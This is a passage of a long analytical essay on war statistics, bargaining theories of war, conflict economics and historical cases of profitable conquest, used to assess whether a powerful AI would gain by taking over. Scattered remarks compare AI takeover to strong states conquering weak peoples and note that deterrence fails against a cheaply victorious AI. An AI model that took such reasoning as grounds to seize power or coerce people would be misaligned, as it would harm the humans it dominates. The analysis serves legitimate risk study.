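Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same list of wars as Clauset but modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest. They looked for a change-point, a date after which the distribution of deaths differs, and found that 1950 was the most likely. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that there was a clear difference before and after. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds evidence from how often the word "anti-war" appears in print. This evidence helps only if attitudes and battle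 deaths changed at the same time, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption.

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm that could detect any number of change-points, after testing it on artificial data. They found changes around 1910 and 1950 in both raw deaths and deaths per head, and less consistent ones in the 1830s and 1994. This suggests that the first half of the twentieth century was exceptionally violent, and that part of the later decline was a return to more normal levels.

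The choice between raw deaths and deaths per head made more difference in *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020), which included civil wars and so had 570 cases. With raw deaths, the estimated probability of a decline never rose above 37 percent, whichever year van Weezel chose as the turning point. With deaths per head, it passed 66 percent for a turning point in 1940 and was highest for one in 1947.

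*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat and colleagues, makes the best case for a decline because it uses better data. It draws on Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, regardless of who fought them. By contrast, for most of the nineteenth century, the Correlates of War list includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when Europeans were conquering much of both. Many of the missing wars were attacks by strong states on weaker peoples, which resemble an AI takeover more than wars between equals do.

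In that list, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. Of the wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median for the whole period, 28 began after 1950, when the old rate implied about 40. A gap that large would happen by chance roughly 3 percent of the time. There is no good evidence of a slowdown in the largest quarter of wars, though the method used would probably miss one. The evidence of a slowdown also looks weaker when the comparison is with 1900–1950 alone, when wars were less frequent than in the nineteenth century but far deadlier.

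Even the trend in total deaths depends on how they are counted. Wars killed more soldiers per year after 1950 than in the nineteenth century, but less than half as many relative to the world's population. Counting only battle deaths also leaves out most of the victims of some earlier wars. Project Mars records roughly 100,000 battle deaths in the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, but historians think tens of millions of people died in all. Including deaths from disease and famine would probably make the decline steeper. Part of the decline, however, is due to military medicine saving many wounded soldiers rather than to less fighting.

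Spagat and colleagues connect the change around 1950 with the Korean War. The North tried to conquer the South, then American-led forces tried to conquer the North. Both attempts failed with enormous losses, and the war nearly went nuclear. Afterwards the great powers mostly respected one another's spheres of influence and fought limited wars at the margins, often in poor countries. If this explanation is right, peace between the strongest states depended heavily on each side's ability to ruin the other. The same deterrent would restrain evenly matched AIs, but not an AI that could win without suffering much damage.

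### The return of war between states

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the leading source on organised violence, counts a conflict once it has caused 25 battle deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP*, which announced the figures for 2025, reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the programme's records begin in 1946. Thirteen, the most since 1992, passed the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in the year that defines a war. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists among these Russia's war in Ukraine and clashes between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia.

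About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Deliberate killings of civilians rose from 14,200 to about 76,500, the most since 1994, mainly because of massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), the annual overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same UCDP data but gives a slightly higher total of more than 255,000.

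Some kinds of violence declined. Conflicts between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, fell from 79 to 75 and killed about 14,500 people, the fewest since 2013. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) reports an especially large drop in killings among Mexican cartels. Deaths in the war between Israel and Hamas also fell, to 14,400, as ceasefires took hold.

The Uppsala total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people, which is below the global homicide rate of about 5. But it is three times the rate in 2019, when *Organized violence, 1989–2019* (Pettersson and Öberg, 2020) recorded almost 75,600 deaths. In 1994, the Rwandan genocide alone killed about 14 of every 100,000 people in the world. Battle deaths in the Second World War averaged about 120 per 100,000 people a year, compared with fewer than 2 in conflicts involving states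 in 2025.

PRIO ranks 2025 as the third-deadliest year since the Cold War, after 1994 and 2021. The ranking depends on revisions to earlier figures. *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, by Davies, Engström and colleagues, had put deaths in 2022 at 310,000. The recent increase reflects more than one bad year. According to DW, PRIO found that fighting killed more people in the last five years than in the two decades before 2021.

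### What a low average leaves open

Conventional wars have very probably begun less often since 1950 than before. A random person's risk of dying in battle has also clearly been far lower, even in the worst recent years, than it was in the first half of the twentieth century. No one knows whether the chance of a gigantic war has fallen, and the rise in fighting since 2020 makes it harder to assume that the quieter pattern will last. Pinker himself accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive.

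The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is small. None of the 252 wars in Project Mars killed a fifth of humanity, but if each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, there would still be an 8 percent chance that none did. Since 1950, wars have occurred at a rate of about 80 a century. At that rate, a 1 percent risk per war would make such a catastrophe more likely than not within a hundred years. The true risk is presumably much lower, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from understanding why wars start and what limits them.

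## Why rational agents fight although fighting is wasteful

War destroys things that somebody could have used, so whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. The central puzzle about war, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is why they fight anyway.

Some wars may happen because leaders are irrational, or because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and taxpayers suffer the losses. Fearon, a political scientist, set these cases aside and asked why rational leaders who consider all the losses would fight. The same question arises about the rational AI that optimists and pessimists both imagine.

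Fearon thinks the common explanation of war, that somebody expects to profit from it, is incomplete. A state that expects to profit from a war could usually profit more by threatening one and accepting concessions, so a good explanation has to show what prevents that deal.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 70 percent chance of taking all of it, and the war costs A 10 and B 15. On average, A gets 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and B gets 30 − 15 = 15. These amounts are the disagreement point, or what each party gets if bargaining fails. A prefers any share above 60 to war, and B prefers any share above 15. Both are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 60 and 85 and B the rest. These divisions make up the bargaining range.

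In general, let *p* be A's chance of victory and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs, as fractions of the prize. A's share can then lie anywhere from

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so a deal is possible whenever war costs anything. If the two sides have little to gain from beating each other, the costs are large relative to the prize and the range is wide. Risk aversion widens it further, because a cautious side will give up something to avoid a gamble.

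But a peaceful deal can leave the weaker side with little or nothing. If A had a 95 percent chance of winning, A would expect 85 from war and B would expect 5 − 15 = −10. B would rather give up the whole prize than fight, so A could get anything from 85 to 100 without fighting.

This complicates statement 4 of the optimistic argument, which compares war with *T*, the amount an AI expects to get by staying within the law. In Fearon's model, the two sides bargain over the peaceful payoff under the threat of war, so a party that is more likely to win a war also gets more without one. Because war is wasteful, the stronger party has a reason to threaten rather than attack, but that doesn't give it a reason to leave the weaker party with much.

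### Private information and bluffing

The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100, each of whom can go to war for all of it at a cost of $20. If both know that the odds are even, each expects $30 from war, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

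Rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds of winning. If they disagree, one side must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own army. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie.

Suppose that A doesn't know whether war would cost B 15 or only 5. B would let A have up to 85 in the first case and up to 75 in the second. If A demands 75, it will certainly get it. If A demands 85, B gives in if its costs are high and fights if they are low, and war gives A 60 on average. When A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 85 gives A an average of 80, which is more than the certain 75. A therefore demands 85 and accepts a 20 percent risk of war. B can announce that its costs are low, but it would announce this in either case, so A learns nothing.

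B can make its warning more believable by mobilising troops, since a bluffing government might not dare to. But mobilisation is convincing largely because it creates a real danger of war.

German leaders faced this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected such talk, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain may not have realised until late in the crisis that it needed to give a stronger warning.

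Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining their plan of attack would have ruined it. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

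*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that private information explains the start of a war better than its length. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, as Powell notes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. Better information can also make war more likely. Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, whereas in the standard models a state that knew exactly what its enemy would accept would always rather make that concession than fight.

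### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them can't bind itself to keep a bargain once breaking it becomes profitable. Powell argues that this commitment problem usually comes from a rapid shift in power.

Suppose C and D have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. Each side would lose 10 in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. C would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year. But D is getting stronger, so next year C's chance will be only 10 percent.

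- If C fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus 10, which is 130.
- If C waits, D can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year D could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war and will accept nothing less, which leaves C at most 20. C's total is then at most 120.

So C attacks, and D can expect only 50. Both would have preferred a deal in which C took all of this year's 100 and 40 of next year's, which would have given C 140 and D 60. D would promise this now, but next year it would have no reason to hand over more than 20.

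Powell's general rule is that fighting follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two sides would lose by going to war. Here the surplus is 20. The amount D can secure by fighting rises from 50 to 80, so the shift is 30 and exceeds the surplus.

Fearon explains that a declining state like C attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears an invasion. The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Humans dealing with an AI that grew stronger every year could find themselves in C's position.

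C attacks only if its chance of victory will fall from 70 percent to below 20. Powell acknowledges that the theory may seem to need implausibly large shifts, and adds that a declining side can partly make up for its losses by spending more on arms. But smaller shifts can cause war when the two sides have more years ahead of them. If C and D had 100 to divide in each of ten years, and a war still cost each side only 10, a fall from 70 to 64 percent would be enough for C to attack.

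A rising power can sometimes buy peace. If D could borrow slightly more than 10 from abroad and give it to C this year, C would no longer gain by attacking. D could also give up some of the sources of its new strength. European states similarly compensated their rivals after gaining territory. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses having each party deposit a large sum that it would lose by breaking the agreement. These remedies all work only if the stronger party can't take back what it has handed over.

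When two sides bargain over something of military value, such as the Golan Heights, a concession can shift power between them. This need not cause a war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each small concession makes the other side only slightly stronger. The side under pressure keeps giving ground because, at every step, conceding a little more leaves it no worse off than fighting would. War becomes likely if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would greatly change the odds of winning a war.

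Fearon illustrates the incentive to strike first with two gunslingers and no sheriff to stop them. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose A and B still have war costs of 10 and 15, but A's chance of winning is 85 percent if it attacks first and 55 percent if B does. A can expect 85 − 10 = 75 from attacking first, so it will hold back only if it gets at least 75. B can expect 45 − 15 = 30 from attacking first, so it will hold back only if A gets no more than 70. No division satisfies both conditions.

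Fearon doubts that many wars begin in quite this way. In 1914, European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks that such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, which makes bluffs and misjudgements more dangerous. Powell considers these advantages another case of shifting power, because a side that stops to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

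Rational agents might fight over **indivisible goods**, prizes that seem impossible to share. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain, and two candidates could not easily have shared the throne. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could cause a rational war but thinks it rarely does, since the parties can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the deal. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid a war.

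Powell goes further and argues that a better deal than war exists even for an indivisible prize, such as a throne. If A and B held a lottery for the prize with the same odds as their war, A could expect 70 instead of 60 and B could expect 30 instead of 15. But the loser of the draw may decide to fight after all, which is again a commitment problem.

### Choosing between producing and taking

In these bargaining models, the prize already exists. Economists of conflict also study how much people will produce when others can take their output. In their models, each side divides its resources between production and predation, which means using force or threats to take what others produce. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews this work, much of which began with the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer.

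The models use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's arms into a chance of winning. If the two sides have *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> units of arms, the most common version gives the first side a chance of

*G*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*G*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *G*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>).

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. A side with twice as many arms as its opponent wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and eight times in nine if *m* is 3.

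Now suppose two equal sides each have *R* units of resources. Each unit can become either one unit of arms or one unit of output, and the winner takes everything that both have produced. If both sides already have *G* units of arms, one more unit raises its owner's chance of winning by *m*/4*G*, and the prize is 2(*R* − *G*). That unit also reduces the prize by 1, half of which its owner could have expected to get. The gain and the loss balance when

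*G* = *mR* / (*m* + 1).

If *m* is 1, each side puts half of its resources into arms. If each starts with 100 units, it can expect to end up with only 50, whereas it would keep all 100 if property were secure. The waste occurs even if they never fight, because each side needs the arms to bargain and to deter the other. Less decisive weapons reduce the waste. If *m* is a quarter, arms take only a fifth of resources.

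With this formula, peace between two unarmed sides is never stable, because either side could take everything by acquiring even the smallest weapon. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers this unrealistic because some victims have places to hide, and a victor may get tired or fail to find all the spoils. He proposes a formula based on the difference between the two sides' arms instead of their ratio, so that a defenceless side still keeps something.

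In one of Hirshleifer's examples of the difference formula, neither side arms when the prize is worth 100 to each, but they would arm for any larger prize. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on arms, the second gives up and spends nothing, and the first gets 93 percent of the prize without a fight.

### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that the poorer side in these contests often improves its position relative to the richer side, because it has more reason to fight hard.

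The table shows how it works when *m* is 1 and all output can be seized. In the first three rows, the two sides are equally productive.

| Resources of the two sides | Income if property is secure | Expected income if both can arm | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 50 and 50 | falls from 200 to 100 |
| 120 and 80 | 120 and 80 | 50 and 50 | falls from 200 to 100 |
| 180 and 20 | 180 and 20 | 94 and 43 | falls from 200 to 137 |
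| 100 and 100, with the first side four times as productive | 400 and 100 | 83 and 167 | falls from 500 to 250 |

In the second row, each unit of arms reduces the common pool by one unit of output and is equally effective at claiming that pool, whichever side makes it. Both sides therefore make 50 units, which is well under half of the richer side's resources but most of the poorer side's. In the third row, the poorer side puts all its resources into arms. It is still weaker, but it can expect more than twice its secure income.

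In the last row, the less productive side ends up more powerful because it gives up only one unit of output for each unit of arms, while its opponent gives up four. The less productive side therefore arms more heavily and has a two-in-three chance of taking everything.

The paradox has limits. Hirshleifer finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side if conflict is decisive enough. In the third row, raising *m* from 1 to 4 would increase the richer side's share of output from 68 percent to 93 percent, above its 90 percent share of resources. The table also assumes that both sides' arms are equally good. If the first side in the top row would win 99 percent of the time with equal quantities of arms, it could expect 91 and its opponent 9, even though the opponent would spend 91 of its 100 units on arms.

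These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any real conflict. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions.

### Joint loss and private gain

The two sides' combined total falls in every row of the table, which supports the optimists' claim that conflict is wasteful. But in the last two rows, one side can expect more than it would have if property were secure, so conflict may still make that side richer. Determining whether real conquerors gained would require historical evidence.

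Even in Fearon's model, war is worse than a deal only on average. If A fights B for the prize of 100 and wins, it has 90 left after paying for the war, more than the 85 it could have got from the best possible deal. The bargaining range shows that A should have preferred many of the available deals before it knew the result, but not that A will regret the war afterwards.

A war may also benefit only part of a country. Powell describes a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. A peaceful settlement would leave more for the country as a whole, but the government may prefer a larger share of a smaller total. Its domestic rivals could try to prevent the war by promising the government a share after it lost office, but they would then have no reason to keep that promise.

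Having to stay armed every year can make war attractive too. Suppose the two equal sides in the top row of the table face each other every year, and armed peace leaves each with 50 a year. A war would wipe out all of the first year's output, but the winner would then control all 200 units of resources and need no more arms. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect nothing in the first year and, on average, 100 in every later year. Over three years, war is worth 200 to each side and armed peace only 150. Unarmed peace would be worth 300, but neither side can trust the other to disarm.

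Concern for the future helps to keep the peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where victims can retaliate, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas emphasise that it can encourage war when one war can end the contest. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the government would then have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start the war at the best available moment.

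## Whether conquest and coercion made the winners richer

A war can destroy wealth overall and still leave the winner richer, so we have to look separately at what happened to total wealth, to the winner and to the loser. The optimistic argument about AI depends mostly on what happened to the winner, because an agent deciding whether to attack may not care about anyone else's losses.

### Angell's argument and the cost of war

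The British journalist Norman Angell made the classic case against conquest in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He argued that a modern country's wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by trying to seize them. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German merchants and banks that had money in London. If the invaders respected private property, they would gain very little. Germany had annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, but the farms and factories there still belonged to their old owners. Angell also pointed out that investors trusted some weak states more than strong ones. Belgium's 3 percent bonds sold for 96, while Germany's sold for 82.

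Four years before the First World War, Angell argued that war was futile, and feared that governments would fight because they hadn't understood this. People often misremember him as having claimed that war had become impossible. The weak point in his argument is that he expected a conquered province's taxes to pay for governing the province, but a conqueror can spend them on itself.

Later research confirms that war reduces total output. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 60 economies from 1870 to 2023. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting took place fell almost 10 percent below its earlier trend within about four years. It took about twelve years to recover, although the median war lasted two. Prices rose about 20 percent above trend. Output also fell in countries that traded heavily with the war zone, by about 2 percent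 in a country whose imports from there had been worth 3 percent of its output.

Glick and Taylor (2010), in *Collateral Damage*, estimated how much wars since 1870 have reduced trade for both warring and neutral countries. Using the two world wars as examples, they concluded that the lost trade might have cost at least as much as direct losses such as the deaths of workers.

The winners' results are more mixed. Federle and colleagues found that output did not fall, on average, in countries that fought only on other people's soil. Losing countries did worse than winning ones, but even winners lost output if the fighting took place at home. Output probably overstates how well the countries that fought abroad did, because it includes shells and tanks, which do nothing for living standards. But the study uses present-day borders throughout, so it doesn't count what annexed land produces as part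 of the winner's output. The study is strong evidence that hosting a war is ruinous, but much weaker evidence about whether a successful attacker profits.

### Whether trade prevents war

*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, tests whether trade between two countries makes them less likely to fight, using military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. In its model, as in Fearon's, rational leaders sometimes fight because each side has private information. The model assumes that war destroys trade, so countries that trade more with each other have more to lose by fighting, and their disputes are less likely to escalate. The data fit this prediction, and the effect was large for countries close to each other.

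But they also found that two countries were more likely to fight if they were more open to trade with the rest of the world. A country has less to lose by attacking a neighbour that sells it oil if it has ten other suppliers. The Cato Institute, however, describes other research in which openness to world trade made conflict less likely, perhaps because foreign businesses prefer a peaceful partner. In an interview for VoxEU's *Make trade not war?*, Martin discussed a similar split in civil wars, where trade deters severe conflicts but encourages milder ones.

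Trade therefore restrains an attacker to the extent that the victim would be hard to replace as a trading partner. Growth in world trade can weaken that restraint even while it makes everyone richer.

### The accounts of the British Empire

In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tried to work out who gained from the British Empire between 1860 and 1912. Balachandran (1990) reviews their methods in *Imperialism*. Davis and Huttenback began with the profits of 482 British-owned firms. Until the early 1880s, firms operating in the empire were more profitable in most industries than firms in Britain or in foreign countries. The empire firms then did worse until the early years of the twentieth century, and slightly better than firms in Britain after that.

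British taxpayers paid most of the cost of defending the empire. Defence cost just over £1 per person a year, about a fifth of what people saved. Davis and Huttenback calculated that if Britain had no empire and spent as much on defence as France and Germany did, each person would have been £0.63 a year better off. Subsidies, cheap loans to colonies and other help raised the yearly cost of empire to £0.95 per person.

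The empire may have been a bad investment for Britain as a whole, even though it profited the people who owned shares in it. Davis and Huttenback searched the shareholder registers of 260 companies and found that aristocrats, gentlemen and London businessmen especially favoured imperial shares. Londoners made up 58.5 percent of shareholders in imperial companies but only 20.8 percent in domestic ones (figures reproduced in Gresham College, 2023). The upper classes also got more out of imperial subsidies than they paid in tax, at the expense of the middle classes.

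Other historians dispute much of this accounting. Avner Offer, in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, criticises the way Davis and Huttenback derived investors' returns from company accounts, and argues that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Balachandran objects that Davis and Huttenback neglected the flow of money from the colonies to London, which Indian nationalists had complained about since the nineteenth century. Gresham College's *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* sets out the nationalists' argument that British rule drained India of capital. When India borrowed to build railways, for example, much of the money went to directors in England and to European staff, who sent part of their salaries home.

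The Institute of Economic Affairs (2024), a free-market think tank, also concludes that the empire was quite possibly a net loss for Britain. It points out that Britain's most important trading partners in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were other industrialising countries, not its colonies. A critical reply on a University of Sussex blog agrees that the data are patchy and calls even the trade and investment figures mostly guesswork.

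Davis and Huttenback's accounts also begin in 1860, after some of the most profitable taking had ended. The East India Company had taken over the land taxes of Bengal in 1765, and Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

### What Germany took from France

Angell's followers later argued that an industrial country would be especially hard to exploit, because its people would be nationalistic and well organised. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested this on the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless occupier could usually profit from conquest. Industrial societies had more to take and gave the occupier more ways to coerce people. He valued a conquered industrial country at half the economic worth of a committed ally, which he considered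 a conservative estimate.

Liberman also found occupations that were unprofitable. Some occupiers lacked the will to be ruthless or cared more about strategy than income. Others held territory that was too undeveloped, or had too little time to profit from their investments. In *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev was sceptical and asked whether conquest was paying in places such as Bosnia and Chechnya. But those places offered an occupier much less than Belgium or France had.

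The best-measured case is France between 1940 and 1944. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, describe how it worked:

1. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the "costs of occupation", far more than the occupation cost.
2. The Bank of France created the money and credited it to a German account.
3. The Germans spent it on French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued their own currency by at least 50 percent.
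4. The French government at Vichy tried to limit inflation by raising taxes, selling bonds, and controlling wages and prices.

Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, told the French that "with that money the Germans will be able to buy the whole of France". France's payments to Germany took 37 percent of French output in 1941 and more than 55 percent in 1943. Adjusted for inflation, they came to 111 percent of France's 1939 output, not counting goods that the Germans seized.

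The historian Alan Milward estimated that over the whole war, Germany's revenue from occupied countries equaled 40 percent of what it raised from its own taxes. France supplied 42 percent of this occupation revenue, so French payments alone equaled about 17 percent of German tax revenue.

The French economy shrank, and French people bore most of the burden. Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 percent for twenty years. In the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), they describe their estimates as lower bounds. Forced labour in Germany and wage and price controls made things worse.

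Germany could take so much largely because the French government collected it. Many French politicians thought cooperating was better than letting the Germans seize things violently. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Vichy handed over far more money and workers than the armistice required, because its leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good position in the new Europe.

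By contrast, the Allies did not control the German government after the First World War, and it defaulted on the reparations it owed. Germany also borrowed more from abroad than it repaid, so money flowed into the country on balance.

Occupying France was thus very profitable for Germany while it lasted. But Germany could get that income only by going to war, and the war ended with its cities in ruins and foreign armies dividing the country. Conquest therefore looks profitable here only if one considers the occupation apart from the rest of the war.

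### Slavery and the conquest of the Americas

British ships carried over 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807. Historians have argued for decades about whether this helped pay for the Industrial Revolution. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) uses records of the compensation Britain paid slaveholders after abolition, which show where in Britain the owners lived.

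People in already prosperous places may have invested more in slavery, so Heblich and colleagues looked for differences in slavery wealth that were due to luck. Bad weather lengthened the Atlantic crossing, and more captives died on longer voyages. Traders who had such voyages lost money and were more likely to leave the business. Places whose slave-trading families had better luck held more slavery wealth in 1833. They also had more cotton mills, more factory workers and fewer farm workers, although they had not differed significantly from other places before Britain entered the trade.

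Heblich and colleagues then used a model of the economy to estimate that slavery wealth raised British income by 3.5 percent, equal to about a decade of growth at the time. In the model, capital owners' income rose by 11 percent and workers' welfare by about 3 percent, while landowners lost just under 1 percent. Income rose by more than 40 percent in the places most involved in slavery.

The weather comparison is good evidence that slavery wealth changed where British industry grew, but the national figure depends on the model. Earlier estimates vary widely. Conventional estimates put profits from the slave trade at about 0.5 percent of national output, while Barbara Solow put profits from slaveholding at about 5 percent. Robert Thomas and Richard Bean calculated that Britain made no profit from the plantations.

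Even if Heblich and colleagues are right, slavery accounts for only a small part of Britain's later growth. It still made Britain a few percent richer, and ordinary workers shared in the gain. But the total also has to include the losses of the millions of people who were enslaved, who lost their freedom and in many cases their lives.

The losses in the Americas were larger still. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) uses 119 published regional estimates to put the population of the Americas in 1492 at about 60 million, with a likely range of 45 to 78 million. It estimates that the population had fallen by about 90 percent a century later, a loss of about 54 million people, or at least a tenth of humanity.

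These numbers are very uncertain because epidemics often arrived before the Europeans, and there was no earlier census. Estimates of Hispaniola's population before contact range from 60,000 to 8 million. Koch and colleagues also estimate that about 56 million hectares of farmland, roughly the area of France, returned to natural vegetation.

Disease caused most of this loss, and the conquerors did not plan it. It made conquest much easier but also deprived them of workers. Wages rose in Peru, as they had for survivors of the Black Death in Europe, and silver production fell. The Spanish government responded in 1573 with the *mita*, a system of forced labour that lasted until 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica.

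In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary. She used only a stretch in southern Peru where both sides had similar altitudes and ethnic groups and had paid similar taxes just before the mita began. Household consumption today is around 25 percent lower on the side that had to send workers, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common. The household survey covers few districts, but the data on children's heights cover about four times as many.

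Dell traces the difference to land and roads. Spain discouraged large estates in mita districts because they would have competed with the mines for labour. Outside those districts, landowners had secure property and lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use. After the mita ended, Peru abolished communal landholding in the mita districts without giving peasants enforceable titles, so others confiscated much of their land. Spain had conquered both sides of the boundary, so the 25 percent gap measures only the lasting harm of the mita, not any harm that conquest did to both sides.

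The Spanish crown gained a lot of silver, but it had to pay for enforcement and for conscripts' journeys of up to 1,000 kilometres each way. It spent much of the silver on European wars, and Philip II still defaulted on his debts four times. The crown and the mine owners clearly profited for a long time, but it is much less clear that Spaniards in general became richer.

### Conquest and the growth of states

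Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, argues in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that conquest eventually benefited even the descendants of the conquered. The winners of wars absorbed the losers into larger states, whose rulers stopped their subjects from fighting one another because fighting reduced tax revenue. People in these larger, safer territories could trade more and specialise. Morris estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people in Stone Age societies died violently, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the twentieth century, including both world wars.

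He doesn't think every war had this effect. For about a thousand years, he says, raiders from the Eurasian steppe broke up large states as fast as others could build them. He considers war a terrible way to create peaceful societies, but doubts that people have found another that works.

If Morris is right, the record of rising wealth and falling violence is poor evidence against conquest, because much of the cooperation took place inside borders set by conquest. Violence among Bronze Age Mesopotamians declined as city-states grew into kingdoms, which fits his account.

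His starting figure is doubtful, however, since the skeletons that Eisner and Peng reviewed point to a much lower share of violent deaths. James C. Scott argues in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states often made life worse for their subjects, many of whom tried to escape. Conquest may also have gone on for too long. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel argues that modern growth began in Europe because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire, which left many states competing for people and ideas. The Dutch and the Swiss built rich countries through alliances between small provinces, though they also fought to defend themselves.

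Even where Morris's account holds, most of the benefits came generations later, too late to compensate the people who lost the wars. The benefits also depended on a ruler who needed live subjects. European settlers in North America often wanted the land more than anything its inhabitants could produce, and they drove the inhabitants out.

### When taking paid

The conditions that seem to have mattered most were a large gap in power, wealth that the winner could seize without the owners' goodwill, and little resistance afterwards.

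| Case | Gap in power | What the winner took | Resistance | Gain to the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish Peru | Very large after epidemics | Silver, land, forced labour | Usually too weak to stop it | Large for the crown, doubtful for Spain |
| British slavery | Very large | Forced labour | Frequent, but usually unsuccessful | Perhaps 3.5% of national income |
| France, 1940–1944 | Large | Money, goods, labour | Limited, with a government that cooperated | Large until Germany lost the war |
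| German reparations, 1920s | Much smaller in practice | Money | Default | Little or none |
| British Empire, 1860–1912 | Large, but costly to maintain | Mainly returns on trade and investment | Varied | Positive for many investors, probably negative for taxpayers |

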